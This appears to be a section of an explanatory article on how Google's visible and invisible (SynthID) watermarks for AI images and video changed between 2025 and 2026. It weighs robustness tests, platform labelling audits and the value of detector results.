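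The recording establishes consent to create the avatar, and the user then decides how to use it. Someone who gained access to the account might be able to make convincing videos of its owner, unless Google checks again at that point. The recording also would not have protected the woman in the sari, because the person who altered her picture needed only a photograph.

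## Why did Google add a visible watermark in 2025 and make it optional in 2026?

Google's filters and consent checks act before a tool produces a file. The company relies on watermarks to help people recognize the fakes that get through, and Woodward has announced two changes to its rules on visible ones. In May 2025, Google put a small visible mark on most Veo videos, at a time when few people could check for SynthID. In August 2026, it let users turn visible marks off, which many had asked for.

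### The "Veo" mark of May 2025

For its first ten days, Veo 3 relied on SynthID alone. On May 30, 2025, Google announced in *We're bringing Veo 3 to more countries* (2025) that it was adding a visible watermark to all videos except those that Ultra subscribers made in Flow. It called the mark an additional step to help people identify AI-generated content. The SynthID Detector had opened to early testers only the week before, and Google said it planned to expand access soon.

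Woodward announced the mark in a thread on X. He called it "a first step" while Google worked to make the detector available to more people, according to a Mashable article that Creative Collaboration reposted as *Google’s visible watermark on Veo 3 videos is practically invisible* (2025). He may have meant that clearer labels would follow, or that the mark was a stopgap until ordinary people could check for SynthID. The second reading seems more natural because he mentioned the detector in the same sentence. Still, he is not known to have said at the time that the mark might become optional.

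Google's post did not explain the exemption for Ultra subscribers. It described Flow as a tool for filmmakers, who would want footage without a visible watermark. The exemption is odd as a safety rule, because a subscriber's clip can be just as convincing as anyone else's. The subscription price might deter a teenager making a prank video, but it would not deter a well-funded propaganda operation.

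The mark was a pale "Veo" in the lower right corner. Mashable's reporters were looking for it in their own test video and still needed a few seconds to find it. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at UC Berkeley, told them that most people scrolling through a feed were unlikely to notice it. Negar Kamali, who studies how well people detect AI-generated content, wanted a more noticeable mark or a note from the platform beside the video. *Google Veo 3 coming to India soon* (Kumar, 2025) reported complaints that the mark was easier to see in some scenes than in others. Google's spokesperson sent Mashable a statement about responsible development and clear policies, much like the one TIME received, but did not address the mark's size.

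### Image checks in the Gemini app, November 2025

Google gave the public its first simple way to check for SynthID on November 20, 2025. Anyone could upload an image to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI had made it. Kohli and Richardson (2025), in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, explained that Gemini would look for the watermark and also use "its own reasoning" to answer. Its answers call for some care, because of these two methods, only detecting a watermark provides strong evidence. Google also began adding C2PA metadata to images from the new Nano Banana Pro.

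Google kept the Gemini sparkle on images from free and Pro users but left it off Ultra subscribers' images. Ultra, the most expensive plan, was now exempt from visible marks on both images and Flow videos.

The exemption didn't always work. In March 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Ultra subscribers were finding watermarks on videos that should have had none. A volunteer expert on Google's forum said the system adds the mark whenever it fails to verify a subscription. The volunteer also suggested that people in the European Union and the United Kingdom might see marks on any plan because of EU law. Google is not known to have confirmed either explanation.

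### The switch of August 2026

In July 2026, Woodward asked users for their biggest complaints about Gemini. Thousands replied, and removing the visible watermark was among the ten most common requests. He said the team would consider it, according to Android Authority's *Google might soon let you skip the Gemini watermark* (2026).

On August 14, Woodward announced a new setting as "Papercut fixed," using a software term for a small but persistent annoyance. He said users could turn visible marks on or off in Gemini and Flow, with Google Search to follow (Thurrott, 2026). The setting covers Nano Banana images, Omni videos and songs from Google's music model Lyria, "except in countries where it's required by law to keep them." According to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images*, it affects only what a user makes after changing it. The announcement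 did not mention a subscription requirement, so removing visible marks, previously a benefit of the Ultra plan, now seems to be available to everyone.

Woodward also gave a rationale, which Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini* quotes: "We're striking a balance here between creative control and safety." He wrote that SynthID and C2PA metadata would remain, so people could still use Gemini or Search to check whether an image was AI-generated. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* still noted that Google had given no specific reason for the change. The list of complaints is the clearest known cause. Woodward described the trade-off, but he is not on record explaining why the right balance changed between 2025 and 2026.

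That list is good evidence of what Gemini's users wanted but poor evidence about safety, because Woodward asked the people who make the images, not those who come across them later.

### Where the law requires a visible label

The relevant laws differ in whether they require a label that people can see or only one that software can read. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable format, according to a guide to AI labels by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. That requirement does not include a corner logo. Article 50 also requires those who use AI professionally to produce deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The forum volunteer's suggestion that EU law explained the marks on Ultra videos is therefore doubtful, especially since Article 50 was not due to apply until August 2026.

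China requires visible labels, and TechRadar lists it among the countries covered by Woodward's exception. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to make clear to users when realistic images, sound or video come from AI. Google's help page for Flow lists South Korea, India and Vietnam as countries where every video gets a visible mark. Search Engine Journal expected the new Gemini setting to follow the same list, though Google had not published a list for that setting.

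California's AI Transparency Act, by contrast, requires large providers to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. As amended in 2025, it was due to take effect on August 2, 2026. An optional visible mark is compatible with the act. Woodward mentioned legal requirements only as a limit on the new setting, and neither he nor Google has publicly named any of these laws as a reason for it.

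### The case for making the mark optional

The best argument for making the visible watermark optional is that it spoiled legitimate work while doing little to stop forgers. *Omni cannot be used as a tool for production of any kind*, a user complaint, doesn't object to the invisible watermark but says the logo ruled out every use "from an instagram post to a feature film," and that composing shots so the logo could be cropped out was too messy to be practical.

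Another user described a different problem in *Regression*, a bug report on the same forum. Filmmakers often generate a still image and then have Flow turn it into video. Flow treated the sparkle watermark in the still as an object in the scene, so it stayed in the shot, moved about or warped from frame to frame.

Removing the mark is easier for a forger, who can crop it out if the composition doesn't matter. Farid told Mashable that small visible marks are insufficient for this reason. Forgers could also use a tool that adds no visible mark. By July 2026 these included ChatGPT, Midjourney and Google's own AI Studio, according to Android Authority. (Thurrott includes AI Studio in Woodward's title that summer, but his Google author page does not.) A rule that applied only to Gemini and Flow users could not keep unmarked images off the internet.

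This argument is weaker when people repost a clip unaltered, since the corner mark may be the only warning viewers see. Turning the mark off is also easier than cropping it out, because a user changes the setting once and every later file has no visible mark.

### How much editing SynthID survives

Woodward's balance depends on the invisible watermark surviving what ordinary users do to a file. The most detailed figures come from Google's own researchers. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the partner variant, on 10,000 photographs with their 30 everyday edits, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The decoder detected 99.98% of the watermarks when the strength of the edits varied at random, 99.72% when each edit was at its harshest setting, and 98.06% under harsh combinations of edits. The best competing system detected 90.62% in the first test and 83.37% in the second.

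The watermark's payload is more fragile. Under the harshest combinations, the decoder read 89.46% of the payload's bits correctly, so about 14 of the 136 were wrong before any error correction. Google might then be able to detect the watermark but have more trouble telling which company's model the image came from.

These results cover still images and everyday edits, so they do not show how well the watermark survives in video or against someone trying to destroy it. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. Farid, who was unimpressed by the visible mark, called SynthID "quite resilient and difficult to remove."

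There is less independent evidence. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), Ali, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, tested OpenAI's SynthID check. OpenAI had announced in May 2026 that it was adding the watermark to its images. Ali submitted 200 old photographs from Flickr and 200 images that people on X said were made by OpenAI's image model. The check flagged none of the photographs and only 36 of the images from X.

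Most of those misses probably occurred because OpenAI had not yet begun marking images. None of the 145 images posted between April 21 and 24 tested positive, compared with 36 of the 55 (about 65%) posted from April 25 onward. The other 19 may have been made before the rollout reached their creators, or their watermarks may not have survived posting, and we can't tell which from the data. The absence of false alarms on 200 real photographs is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 1.83%. Confirming Google's figure of 0.1% would require a far larger test.

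*Beyond Generation* (2026) instead tested whether Gemini could recognize face images that Gemini had made. It recognized 90% of those with SynthID but no sparkle, and all of those with both. But it also recognized every image in a control group with neither mark, perhaps because the way the researchers prepared those images made their flaws more obvious. The 90% is therefore not a reliable measure of how often SynthID fails, and the difference is not clear evidence for keeping the visible mark.

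### One clip under the old rules and the new

Suppose someone generates a short clip of a flooded subway station and posts it without saying how they made it.

In June 2025, a clip made in the Gemini app had an invisible SynthID watermark in its frames and a faint "Veo" in the corner. A few viewers would have noticed the word, and some of them would have known what it meant. A suspicious viewer who missed it had little way to check the clip, because only selected testers could use the SynthID detector. Clips that Ultra subscribers made in Flow didn't have the visible watermark.

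In September 2026, the same person makes the clip with Omni, with the visible mark turned off. The file leaves Google with SynthID and C2PA metadata. A social media platform could then read the metadata and show a label, but it might discard the metadata instead. Ali found no C2PA metadata on any of the AI images from X, because X strips it on upload. In a Washington Post test described in the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the metadata on a video or let users see it. Only YouTube gave any sign that the footage wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

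Audits of platform labels had similar results. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled 169. In March 2026, Indicator ran a follow-up with more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labeling 67%. YouTube labeled roughly half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images.

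YouTube's result is awkward for its owner, Google. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news media, YouTube correctly labeled every OpenAI item in the March audit. The items it missed must therefore have been made with Google's or Meta's tools.

So the clip may well reach a viewer in September 2026 looking like ordinary footage, with no mark or label. A suspicious viewer is much better off than in 2025, because they can upload the clip to Gemini and get an answer. But people don't suspect a good fake, and viewers who aren't suspicious have lost the one warning that came with the picture.

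Google's own figures suggest that people rarely check. It had watermarked more than 20 billion pieces of content by November 2025 and more than 180 billion images and videos by October 2026, or very roughly half a billion a day. Its checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome were handling a little over one million requests a day, about one for every 500 newly marked files. That ratio overstates the problem, because most of those files probably never reach a stranger and a single check by a journalist can inform thousands of readers. Still, people don't yet check often enough for checking to replace a label.

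Viewers may also have lost less than it seems when the watermark became optional. Fast Company Middle East describes a 2024 study in which labels on AI-manipulated media reduced belief in the claims, but words like "false" worked better than labels that only described how the content was made. A sparkle is even weaker because viewers have to know what it means.

Platforms could make up for much of the loss by checking every upload for SynthID and adding a clear label themselves. The label would not depend on metadata or on viewers being suspicious enough to check. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders eventually to check most of what people share online, and they designed the system for that volume. If platforms already checked and labeled uploads routinely, Woodward's balance would be much easier to defend.

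### The public detector and what a negative result is worth

The SynthID Detector opened to everyone on October 7, 2026, sixteen months after Woodward's "first step" and nearly eight weeks after the switch. *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone to check for AI-made media* (Constantin, 2026) describes a free English-language website that checks images, video and audio. Users have to sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account.

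The detector recognizes media from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Google said support for Apple was coming soon. OpenAI also runs its own verification page. In the week of the switch, Google released Credentio, free software that lets other developers build a check for C2PA metadata into their apps.

A positive result comes with a statement that the file "was made or edited with Google AI" and a warning that it may have changed since. A negative result is weaker evidence. In Ali's test, 164 of the 200 AI images came back negative, probably because most of them had never been marked.

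A SynthID detector's usefulness depends heavily on the share of fakes that carry the watermark. Suppose, hypothetically, that 600 of 1,000 suspicious clips are real and 400 are fake, and that the detector finds 98% of SynthID watermarks and, for simplicity, never flags a real clip. The table compares a case where 150 of the fakes come from tools that use SynthID with one where 350 do.

| Invented example | 150 of 400 fakes have SynthID | 350 of 400 fakes have SynthID |
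| --- | --- | --- |
| Fakes the detector finds | 147 | 343 |
| Fakes that test negative | 253 | 57 |
| Real clips that test negative | 600 | 600 |
| Chance that a negative clip is fake | 30% | 9% |

Before the check, a clip had a 40% chance of being fake. In the first case, a negative result lowers that only to 30%. A perfect detector would barely improve on this, because 250 of the fakes never had a watermark. Wider adoption helps far more than a tougher watermark, so the agreements with OpenAI and the others may matter more than further small gains in Google's robustness tests.

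SynthID's adoption is also limited. Meta uses a separate checker for its own image models, and Reuters found in July 2026 that this checker missed some fakes made with those models after they were cropped. A forger who knows which companies use SynthID can choose another company's generator, so the watermark is probably less common in images meant to deceive than in AI images generally.
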